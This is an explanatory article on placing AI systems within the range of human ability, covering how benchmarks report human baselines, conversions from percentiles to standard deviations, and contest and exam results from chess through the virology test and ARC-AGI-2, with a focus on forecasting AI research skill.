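# Measuring AI progress against the range of human ability, and the missing data on research skill

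## What it means to place an AI system within the human range

Researchers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score is hard to interpret on its own, so many benchmark reports include a human result for comparison, and a system that matches it is called "human level". But people differ greatly on almost any skill worth testing. In chess, for example, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives ratings from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for the world champion, so a "human level" program could have any rating in that range.

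The human range is the stretch from a beginner or weak performer to the best person. Forecasters want to know how fast AI systems move through it, above all in AI research, because systems that do AI research well could speed up the development of their successors. To measure this, forecasters need the human distribution, which is the spread of scores that a defined group of people gets on a test, but most benchmarks offer only a single human score. The group is called the reference population, and it might be all adults, the entrants of a contest or the specialists in a field. "Human baseline" is a looser term for any human result reported beside model results, whether an average, a best attempt or a full distribution.

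### Four things that "human level" can mean

The easiest people to recruit are paid volunteers online. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) recruited 240 of them through the website Prolific and gave each one 30 questions from one of ten benchmarks, mostly on common sense and social reasoning. On average, only 63.5% of participants agreed with the answer the benchmark treats as correct, and on more than a quarter of the questions fewer than half did. Some participants surely made mistakes, but others may have had good reasons to disagree, since several of the benchmarks ask for judgments such as whether a remark is supportive or an act is permissible. The average doesn't distinguish mistakes from reasonable disagreement. Ying and colleagues are interested in whether machines resemble people rather than how they rank against people,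 but their criticism also applies to ranking. When benchmark makers reduce many answers to one majority label, they lose the information about how much people's answers varied.

Experts are a more demanding comparison. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) puts the mean specialist score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at about 70%. That mean could come from a group in which everyone scores between 65% and 75%, or from one in which half score 50% and half score 90%. A model at 80% would beat everyone in the first group but only half of the second. Romero and colleagues also object that AI researchers often choose human participants who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers.

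Other benchmarks use the best human performance as their standard. About nine or ten people attempted each task in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and at least two of them had to solve it within two attempts. By that standard, people can collectively solve the whole test, yet on average only 75% of those who attempted a task solved it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post that collects both figures, reports that the large public part of the task set apparently dominates even this average. A best result also depends on how many people tried, because each extra person can raise the maximum but not lower it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, considers asking a system to match the best person in a sample and notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

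Another human baseline is the pooled panel, which gets credit for a problem if any of its members solves it. The research institute Epoch AI collected data for one while seeking a human baseline on FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath competition* invited people to Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 30 March 2025 and promised each of them at least $150. About forty strong mathematics students and subject experts took part in eight teams of four or five, with 4.5 hours and internet access for 23 problems. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that each team solved three to six problems (13% to 26%), with an average of 19%. Counting every problem that at least one team solved raises the score to about 35%, or eight problems.

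The team average on FrontierMath probably understates what people with the right background can do, because no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects. The pooled score overstates the human level, since it allows humans up to eight attempts at each problem. Epoch AI put the human level for the competition at roughly 20–30%. Reweighting the results to match the difficulty of the full benchmark gave a team average of about 30% and a pooled score of 52%, though Epoch AI expressed doubt about this adjustment. These are all team results, so they reveal little about how individual mathematicians differ.

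The kinds of human baseline do not form a single ranking. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a statistical model that infers latent ability, an unobserved level of skill, from scores on many tests. The model sorts human baselines into tiers, including the skilled generalist, the domain expert, the committee and the top performer. It assumes that a domain expert is at least as good as a generalist, and that a committee is at least as good as any of its members. It does not rank a top performer against a committee of experts, because neither is obviously better.

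### Percentiles, z-scores and the choice of population

A percentile is the share of the reference population that scores below a given result. Burnell and colleagues want to report AI performance as percentiles. They would test a large sample of people on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the AI system, then calculate the percentage of people it outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning.

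The other common way to state a position uses the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores scatter around their mean. A z-score is the number of SDs by which a result lies above or below the human mean:

z = (score − human mean) / SD

Suppose people average 70% on each of two tests, and a model scores 80% on both. The standard deviation of human scores is 5 points on one test and 15 on the other.

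With an SD of 5 points, the model's ten-point lead over the human mean gives a z-score of 10/5 = 2. If human scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that is about the 98th percentile, and roughly 23 people in 1,000 would do better. With an SD of 15 points, the z-score is 10/15, or about 0.67. That is about the 75th percentile, and some 250 people in 1,000 would do better. The model's score and the human mean are the same in both cases, so a report that gave only the mean would hide this difference.

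Another limitation of the test with the wider spread is that it can't show whether a system exceeds the very best people, because a perfect score is only 2 SDs above the mean. This ceiling also means the bell curve is only an approximation, since it would put about 2% of people above 100%. On the test with the narrow spread, a score of 85% is already 3 SDs above the mean.

Both measures also depend on the reference population. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Romero and colleagues aim for the whole world's population, which no test has ever sampled, so they use language models to extrapolate from the groups that have taken existing tests. Someone forecasting AI research would prefer a reference population of AI researchers. The choice can greatly change a system's percentile. A system that equals the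 median working researcher at designing experiments is at the 50th percentile of researchers and, presumably, very near the top of all adults.

Sample size also limits how precisely a system can be placed. With ten people in the sample, a percentile moves in steps of ten points, and a one-in-ten performer can't be distinguished from a one-in-a-thousand performer.

### Units of progress and the two sides of research skill

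A rate of progress can be measured as the change in AI's position within the human range per unit of calendar time. Forecasters of AI research often prefer to measure it per unit of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that one unit covers both kinds of progress. Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten times the computation of the last one, and better algorithms now reach any given performance with a third of the computation previously needed. Effective compute has grown thirtyfold, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a tenfold increase. This unit is useful when the pace of research may change, because a year of accelerated research could produce as much progress as several years at the old pace.

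A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known series, which covers mostly software tasks. Romero and colleagues consider such a scale more meaningful than a benchmark score alone, but caution that its human sample is very specific. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, but this is not a percentile, because it does not measure how many of those people the model would beat.

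Forecasters distinguish two skills in AI research. Research engineering is implementing, running and optimizing experiments once somebody has fixed the problem and the measure of success, such as getting a difficult training run to work overnight. Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results, such as recognizing in advance that a training run is not worth the computing time. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a widely read 2025 scenario of fast AI progress, makes the same distinction. Its "superhuman coder" has to implement experiments far faster than a company's best engineer, but does not have to come up with ideas or set priorities. Two of the forecasters expected that the first such system would also have the research taste of at least the median researcher at a leading AI company. This is a claim about a percentile,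 so checking it would require data on how research taste is distributed among human researchers.

### Who needs the data

In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried to express AI progress in standard deviations (SDs) of human ability. His *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* starts from the point at which AI systems take over AI research inside a company. Greenblatt expected effective compute to jump in the following year and wanted to know how much more skilled the systems would become. He therefore needed to know how many SDs they would gain per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, which he estimated mainly from exams and contests that already had figures for human performance. SDs can be converted into ranks, which are easier to picture. In a profession of two million people, he estimated, 2 SDs above the median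 is about rank 50,000 and 3 SDs is about rank 2,700.

Greenblatt acknowledged that the approximation was messy. He wanted standard deviations within a profession, but some of his figures came from tests such as the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which a far broader group of people takes. A commenter on the post had found one benchmark with percentiles for human experts, in virology, and wished that more benchmarks had them.

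The AI Futures Project, the group of forecasters behind AI 2027, faced the same shortage six months later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will automate coding, and how long it will then take to develop an AI that matches the best human researcher. That second period depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is by then, and how quickly this taste improves. The rate of improvement, called the taste slope, is the number of human SDs of research taste that AI gains per tenfold increase in effective compute.

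The taste slope matters so much because better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which produces better AI, which has better taste. But good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to more than offset this, each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the one before, even with no additional computers and no further gains in coding. Otherwise, taste alone cannot keep progress accelerating. A modest error in the slope can therefore switch a forecast between these two outcomes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also attributes the fast scenarios of the AI Futures Model to superhuman research taste, together with full automation of coding.

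### What stands in the way

Few tests come with a human distribution, and many come with no human result at all. Of the 101 reports audited in *HumanVQA* (2026) on benchmarks for models that interpret images, 49 included a human baseline and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) checked 115 human baselines against a checklist and judged that the usual methods were not rigorous enough, and the documentation not detailed enough, to support firm comparisons between people and models. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, hoped that within a year many benchmark providers would routinely report how long their human participants took and how skilled they were.

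By 2025 there were tests of research engineering, but no established test of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project therefore estimated how fast AI research taste would improve from the speed at which AI systems had crossed the human range on other metrics. To set a starting level, the forecasters picked a time horizon on coding tasks and guessed how much research taste a system with that horizon would have. Kokotajlo described the procedure this way and was not happy with it.

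Skills improve at different rates, so a rate of progress borrowed from other skills may not apply to research. An AI system's capability profile, its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across skills, can differ greatly from any person's. Redwood Research expects that an AI that only competes with top experts in a profession may already be far better than they are at some of its subtasks. The profile also changes as systems improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent speed-up in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up. A computer cannot check a choice of research direction in this way, so the tests with the best human data, mostly exams and contests with definite answers, may be poor guides to the skill that forecasters most want to measure.

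## Games, exams and contests that already rank people

Chess federations, examination boards and contest organizers were ranking people before anyone tested an AI system on the same tasks. A forecaster therefore only has to look up where the system's score falls in the human distribution.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

Computers took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The count starts in 1957 with the Bernstein program, which was probably the first that could play a complete game and had an Elo rating of about 800. (The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how they will score against each other.) It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. That was above both Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating at the time, and Magnus Carlsen's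 2882, the highest up to 2020. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in 1997, but a lower-rated player can win a single match.

The start date is the weak part of this estimate. The rating of 800 comes from a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who seems to give no source for it. Another unsourced diagram shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's figure, partly to avoid exaggerating the width of the human range.

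Go programs took more than 30 years to go from the level of human beginners to beating the best human. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first point to 1987 at the latest and the second to 2017. Early Go programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings, so the 1987 date relies on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki. The 2017 date is also partly inferred. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match that May, but three games are weak evidence. In October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could beat Ke Jie in more than 11% of games, the new one would probably win most of its games against him.

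AI took three years to cross the human range in image recognition, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a collection of photographs that programs sort into categories, with five guesses per picture. The paper counts from 2012, when the neural network AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, to 2015, when another network reached 4.5%. The human figures come from few people. The "untrained" level is the median of five people, the researchers and some friends, who got between 74% and 89% right with no time limit. AlexNet beat the median of 81% but not the best of the five. The "trained" level, a 5.1% error rate, comes from one person, the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images.

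The dates change with the cut-offs used. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project prompted by AI Impacts' question, treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance. It sets beginner level at about twice that rate and superhuman level at half of it, so by its measure AI went from beginner to superhuman between 2013 and 2017. For limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, it counts 18 years from a "better than average" program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. It had little evidence on the lower part of the human range in poker, because researchers tested programs almost entirely against professionals.

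The difference between 49 years for chess and three for ImageNet is partly due to the people being compared. A chess champion is the best of millions of players after a lifetime of practice, while hardly anyone has tried to become good at sorting ImageNet pictures. If people competed at it as they do at chess, the top human score would presumably be higher and AI would take longer to cross the human range. The period also matters, because chess programs spent most of their 49 years on slow computers, whereas the three ImageNet years fell at the start of the deep learning boom, when money, researchers and computing power were increasing rapidly. Calendar time can therefore be misleading. In Go, the field needed three decades to cross the human range, yet a later program, AlphaGo Zero, went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human to above the best in about 25 hours of a single training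 run.

### Turning exam percentiles into standard deviations

Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research post measures AI gains per order of magnitude of effective compute rather than per year. His main evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives their scores on more than thirty exams and contests, mostly with percentiles among human test-takers. Greenblatt used the results for GPT-4 without image input because GPT-3.5 could not read images. This lowers GPT-4's score on exams with diagrams.

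A percentile converts into SDs if human scores follow a bell curve. Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of people below it. For an older model at percentile p₁ and a newer one at p₂,

gap = Φ⁻¹(p₂) − Φ⁻¹(p₁)

On the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, GPT-3.5 scored 149, about the 40th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 161, about the 83rd. On a bell curve, 40% of people fall below a point 0.25 SDs under the mean, and 83% fall below a point 0.95 SDs over it. So

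gap = 0.95 − (−0.25) = 1.20 SDs

Greenblatt did the same for four more tests:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile (no images) | Gap in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 |
| SAT (college entrance) | reading 87th, maths 70th | reading 93rd, maths 89th | 0.5 |
| GRE quantitative (graduate school entrance) | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced high-school course) | 0–7th | 43rd–59th | 1.9 |

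The five gaps average 1.2 SDs, which Greenblatt summarizes as around 1. To convert this into a rate, he estimates that GPT-3.5 was about as good as a model trained with 10 to 30 times less compute than GPT-4, a difference of 1 to 1.5 OOMs. Dividing 1.2 SDs by that difference gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM, hence the figure of "about 1 SD per OOM".

The calculus figure is the least precise of the five because AP exams have only five grades. GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade, which covers the bottom 7% of students, and GPT-4 got the second highest. The gap between them is at least 1.3 SDs, with no upper limit because a bell curve has no lowest value. The GRE verbal figure may be too low, since GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score.

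### Reasoning models and AlphaGo Zero

Contest rankings can be converted to SDs in the same way. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, ranked at the 62nd percentile on Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests and rates the people who enter. The full o1 ranked at the 89th. Those percentiles are 0.31 and 1.23 SDs above the mean, a gap of 0.9. Greenblatt also finds a gap of about 1 SD between o1 and its successor o3, and about 1 SD per model on the AIME, a mathematics exam for American students who have done well on an easier one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) places o1's AIME result among the top 500 students in the country.

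OpenAI said that o3 took ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar factor is plausible for the step from o1-preview to o1. A gain of 1 SD per model would then again be 1 SD per OOM. Unlike in the GPT-4 comparison, however, Greenblatt is counting compute for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. If most of a model's compute went into earlier stages, ten times more reinforcement learning raises the total by much less than ten times, and the gain per OOM of total compute would be well above 1 SD.

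AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely by playing against itself, suggests a faster rate. Greenblatt read its progress off a published training curve. Between hours 15 and 40 of one run, its Elo rating went from 2400, about the level of the 1,000th-best human, to 4000, somewhat above the best. Among 100,000 players, the 1,000th stands about 2.3 SDs above the mean and the first about 4.3, so the program gained roughly 1.9 SDs after rounding. Compute grew by a factor of 40/15, or 0.43 OOMs:

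1.9 SDs / 0.43 OOMs ≈ 4.4 SDs per OOM

Redwood Research's post calls this "closer to 4" but lowers it to a best guess of 2–4, partly because the comparison uses two points in one training run instead of two finished models. Developers usually cut the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, late in a run, and they choose a network size to suit the whole run. A half-trained network can therefore be much worse than the best one that the same compute could have produced, which makes the later progress look too fast. The final AlphaGo Zero had a bigger network and trained for longer, and it seems to have needed more compute to reach both ratings. Greenblatt also thinks the gain might be nearer 1 SD per OOM if the program could not search ahead through possible moves while playing. Go programs also moved through the human range more slowly than 4 SDs per OOM would predict. Greenblatt's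 overall figure for AI is about 1.2 SDs per OOM, with what he calls huge error bars.

### Who sits the exam

The rate implied by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranges from zero to nearly 4 SDs per OOM, depending on the exam. Both models scored 4 out of 6 on the GRE writing test, and the gap between them was also zero on AP English Literature. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared them on an exam for American plastic surgeons in training. GPT-3.5 scored at the 3rd percentile of 1,255 residents and GPT-4 at the 97th, a gap of 3.8 SDs by Greenblatt's method.

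The surgical result is less striking in raw marks. GPT-4 got 78% of the questions right and GPT-3.5 got 51%. That 27-point gap equals 3.8 SDs only because the residents, who have all had similar training, score close together, with an SD of about 7 points. It is also unclear whether SDs from groups as different as surgeons and college applicants should be averaged together.

GPT-4's best-known percentile comes from the Uniform Bar Exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, and researchers disagree about which test-takers the model should be compared with. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400 and put it at about the 90th percentile, up from about the 10th for GPT-3.5. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the 90th percentile holds only against people who sat the Illinois exam in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, and they score much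 lower than candidates in general. Tech Brew (2024) reported that Martínez put GPT-4 at the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays against a July group, and slightly lower against people taking the exam for the first time. The researchers who made the original comparison rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) adds that the original study did not use the standard grading rubrics of real bar exams and presented only GPT-4's best performances.

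Comparing GPT-4 with July candidates instead of February ones lowers its standing from 1.28 SDs above the mean to 0.50. That drop of almost 0.8 SDs is close to what Greenblatt attributes to an order of magnitude more compute. His method is less exposed to this mistake because it uses gaps between models. If July candidates score higher by a fixed amount, GPT-3.5 drops by as many SDs as GPT-4 and the gap stays the same. The gap does change if the new group's scores have a wider or narrower spread, which is why the surgeons' exam is such an outlier.

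### Past papers and repeated attempts

Exam questions circulate online and may end up in a model's training data. OpenAI found a minority of the problems from its exams in GPT-4's training data. For each exam, it also scored GPT-4 without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores.

A model is less likely to have seen the questions on an exam published after its release. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes, using questions published in June 2023, after the model's release. GPT-4 earned 49 of the 229 marks on questions without images, or about a fifth. That scales up to 77 of the full 360 marks, when about 70 was enough for the top 20% of applicants and about 97 for the top 10%. If the questions with images were no harder, GPT-4 ranked between the 80th and 90th percentiles, so its high exam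 percentiles can't all be due to leaked questions.

*Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* raises a subtler objection. People take the bar exam without books, but a model has absorbed so much text that it can in effect take it "open-book". This doesn't matter if the percentile is only meant to show what the model can do. But a bar exam score is also used as a sign of how well a person would do as a lawyer, and recall may account for more of the model's score than of a person's.

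In programming contests, the number of attempts matters more. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a system that the chip company NVIDIA built for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for school students. On the six problems of 2025, the paper's larger model averaged 304 of 600 points with a single answer per problem, far below the gold medal threshold of 438.3. The same model scored 502 when it worked in five rounds. In each round it wrote up to 200 programs per problem, and software picked ten that differed from one another and submitted them. The model then used the resulting scores as guidance for the next round.

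Human contestants may submit 50 solutions per problem, so allowing the model only one answer is unfairly strict. But no teenager can write a thousand programs per problem and choose among them. The model had also trained on solutions to problems from a collection of 22,000. Contestants practise on old problems too, though surely on far fewer. Both 304 and 502 correctly describe what the model did, but they place it very differently in the same human ranking.

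### Contest results up to late 2026

DeepMind (2022) estimated that its program AlphaCode ranked within the top 54% of entrants in programming competitions. Two years later, an OpenAI system placed at the 49th percentile of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and narrowly missed a bronze medal. This was a bigger improvement than the percentiles suggest, because AlphaCode was compared with general contest entrants, while each country sends only a handful of its best students to the IOI.

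OpenAI's 2025 system ranked sixth at the IOI, behind five of the 330 human participants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* gives this as the 98th percentile. Rising from the 49th to the 98th percentile in one year is a gain of about 2.1 SDs, though AI may improve unusually fast on checkable tasks like this.

The 2026 olympiad, held in Tashkent in August, had nearly 400 contestants. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026). NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 on the same problems during the contest, with the same time limits and no internet access. Ficek and colleagues believe it is the first AI system to outscore the best human on an IOI problem set. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 top-end GPUs, so they do not present it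 as a contest on equal resources. When they repeated the problems five times afterwards with their standard procedure, the scores ranged from 495.0, which is below Xu's score, to 545.8.

University students compete in teams of three at the International Collegiate Programming Contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit at the 2025 finals. No human team solved the hardest problem.

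AI took a little longer to beat adult professionals. The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan bring together twelve of the world's best competitive programmers in each of two divisions. The exact division has problems with exact solutions, while entrants in the heuristic division try to maximize their score on an open-ended task. In 2025 an OpenAI model finished second in the heuristic division, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the exact division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions. In the exact division its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. An OpenAI researcher said the system could not have solved most of those problems six months earlier.

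An AI agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI also beat a larger field, placing first among 804 human participants in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. It used about $1,300 of computing.

Mathematics followed nearly the same course. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth a total of 42 points. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 in 2025. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote and one from Huawei each scored 42. Seven of the 666 human entrants also scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). An American investor then gave the problems to four more AI systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that each scored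 42.

### When no entrant is left to beat

A system that beats everyone is at the 100th percentile, and so is any better system that comes after it. That percentile cannot be converted into SDs, because Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. The IMO cannot separate the top systems either, although some people tied with them there. Seven of 666 entrants got full marks, so a perfect score places a system above about 99% of the field, or 2.3 SDs above the mean. All six AI systems get this figure, even if their abilities differ, and no future model can score higher on those problems.

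Raw points can show improvement only until a system earns all of them. NVIDIA's system missed 65 of the 600 IOI points, so a successor could still show some improvement. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in AtCoder's exact division, so a much stronger system would have solved the same five. Solving time does give some further information. In tests on earlier contests, OpenAI's system had typically finished in under an hour, but in this one it took about three hours to solve one problem and even longer to solve another.

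Psyho guessed that the human finalists in the heuristic division would have needed at least a few more days of work to match the AI's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. His estimate measures the AI's lead in human working time, much like a time horizon, and that lead could keep growing after the ranking has stopped changing. But it rests on one expert's guess, and to check it somebody would have to pay the finalists to keep working.

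Chess ratings have no such ceiling, because programs can go on playing each other. The best program in July 2020 had a rating of 3558, some 650 points above Rybka's in 2006. Under the Elo formula, a player who is D points stronger than an opponent can expect this share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The program's rating is 676 points above Carlsen's peak of 2882, which gives it an expected score of 98% against him. But that rating comes mostly from games against other programs, and it doesn't show how many human standard deviations the lead is worth, since no person has ever played at that level.

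## Benchmarks that recruit their own human participants

Most skills have no federation or examination board that ranks people, so benchmark makers have to find their own participants and usually pay them. Most makers test a handful of people or publish only an average. The Virology Capabilities Test, released in April 2025, is an exception because it places each model by percentile among human experts.

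### A panel of 36 virologists

The test has 322 questions on practical laboratory virology. Thirty-six expert virologists answered questions from their own specialties, with internet access, and got 22.1% right on average. This is fairer to the experts, who would presumably do worse outside their own areas. The test compares a model with each expert on the questions that expert answered. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right and reached the 94th percentile among the experts.

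The commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's post who had found this benchmark converted its percentiles into SDs and set them against the models' release dates:

| Model | Release date used | Accuracy | Expert percentile | SDs from the expert mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | June 2023 | 16.8% | 43rd | −0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 25.4% | 61st | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 26.9% | 69th | 0.50 |
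| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75th | 0.67 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35.4% | 89th | 1.23 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94th | 1.55 |

The best straight line through these six points rises by 0.90 SDs a year, which is the commenter's figure. The first and last points alone, 685 days apart, give almost the same answer:

(1.55 − (−0.18)) / 685 × 365 ≈ 0.92 SDs per year

However, the GPT-4 Turbo point is dated June 2023, and OpenAI announced the model in November. With the date corrected, the line rises by about 1.14 SDs a year.

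The commenter extended the trend and expected a model to match a "+6 SD" human virologist around 2030. The arithmetic is correct. A model would have to improve on o3 by 4.45 SDs, which would take 4.9 years at the original rate (early 2030) or 3.9 years at the corrected rate (early 2029).

The prediction is harder to interpret. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion is at least 6 SDs above the mean, and there are far fewer than a billion virologists. Between GPT-4 Turbo and o3, each SD also corresponded to about 15.6 points of accuracy. At that rate, +6 SDs would require a score of about 113%, which is above the test's maximum.

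The panel stops being useful for measuring the best models even sooner than the questions do. If the best model keeps improving by 0.9 SDs a year, it would be about 3 SDs above the mean by the end of 2026, a level that roughly one expert in 740 reaches. It would then probably beat all 36 panelists.

The z-score also doesn't rise in proportion to accuracy. From the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the second, accuracy rose by 6.7 points and the z-score by only 0.17. From the second Sonnet to o1, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points and the z-score by 0.56. In a group of 36, moving from the 75th percentile to the 89th means passing five more people, whose scores were presumably close together. A larger panel would have reduced some of this unevenness.

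### How many people a percentile needs

A percentile calculated from a sample has a margin of error. If a model outscores a share p of n randomly chosen people, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For o3, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 36), or about 4 percentage points. One standard error either way runs from the 90th percentile to the 98th, which is 1.3 to 2.1 SDs above the mean, but a range of that kind contains the true value only about two times in three. At the 94th percentile of 36 people, o3 beat 34 of them and lost to two. An exact 95% interval for 34 out of 36 runs from about the 81st percentile to the 99th, or from 0.9 to 2.5 SDs above the mean. Across that interval, the share of virologists who would be better than o3 ranges from nearly one in five to fewer than one in a hundred.

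The yearly rate is somewhat more reliable, because all six models were compared with the same panel, and an unusually strong or weak panel shifts all their scores in the same direction. Sampling error alone gives the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and o3 a standard error of about 0.35 SDs. Over the 685 days, that is about 0.2 SDs a year, so the commenter's estimate is roughly 0.9 ± 0.2 SDs a year before any correction to the dates.

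Each expert answered only part of the test, so luck had some effect on every expert's score. Luck spreads the human scores out more than skill alone would, which makes a model's distance from the human mean look smaller when it is stated in standard deviations.

Small panels are worst at the top of the human range. The chance that a random sample of n people includes at least one member of the top 1% is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 36 people it is only 30%. To raise it to 95%, the sample must satisfy

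n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298

so about 300 people are needed.

| People tested | Standard error at the 94th percentile | Chance of including someone from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 points | 10% |
| 36 | 4.0 points | 30% |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 63% |
| 300 | 1.4 points | 95% |

By the same calculation, a sample would need about 3,000 people to include someone from the top 0.1%. One such person's result would still be weak evidence, since anyone can have a bad day. These figures also apply only to random samples. Experts who agree to sit a long test may differ from those who decline, and recruiting more volunteers doesn't correct that.

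### The human 100% on ARC-AGI-2

A benchmark can test many people and still report a single human score. ARC Prize, which runs the abstract-puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, tested 407 people in San Diego, and its leaderboard lists the human score as 100%. No participant got that score, and each tried about 33 of the 1,848 puzzles in the pool. The 100% reflects only the rule that at least two people had to solve each puzzle, or part of it.

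Requiring two solvers is a low bar when nine or ten people try a typical puzzle. A puzzle that only three in ten people can solve has an 80% chance of being solved by at least two people out of nine, and one that only one person in nine can solve still has a 26% chance. An average of about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles that ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard, which puts the typical participant's score at around 50%. An AI system that scored 85% would therefore be well below the official human figure but far above the average participant.

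The human score for the previous version, ARC-AGI-1, is 98%, and that score did come from a person who attempted all 100 puzzles. ARC Prize designed the newer test to be harder, but comparing the two figures would suggest that it is slightly easier for people.

The way participants were paid may have lowered the scores on the newer test. They received a fee for showing up and $5 for each puzzle they solved, and they had 90 minutes. Anyone who wanted to earn as much as possible would skip a hard puzzle and look for an easier one.

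ARC Prize has released its human data, so a researcher could estimate a distribution from it. The sample is big enough to reach into the top 1%. But the individual scores are rough. If someone can solve 60% of such puzzles, their score after 33 puzzles would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The researcher would also have to adjust for difficulty, since people saw different puzzles.

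### Two people per task

At the other extreme is a benchmark from November 2026 that asks AI systems to build software agents for businesses. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, had two people attempt each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They remark that human baselines are rare for benchmarks of this kind, and they deserve credit for printing both scores instead of an average:

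| Task | Two human scores | Average AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarizing customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for policy violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
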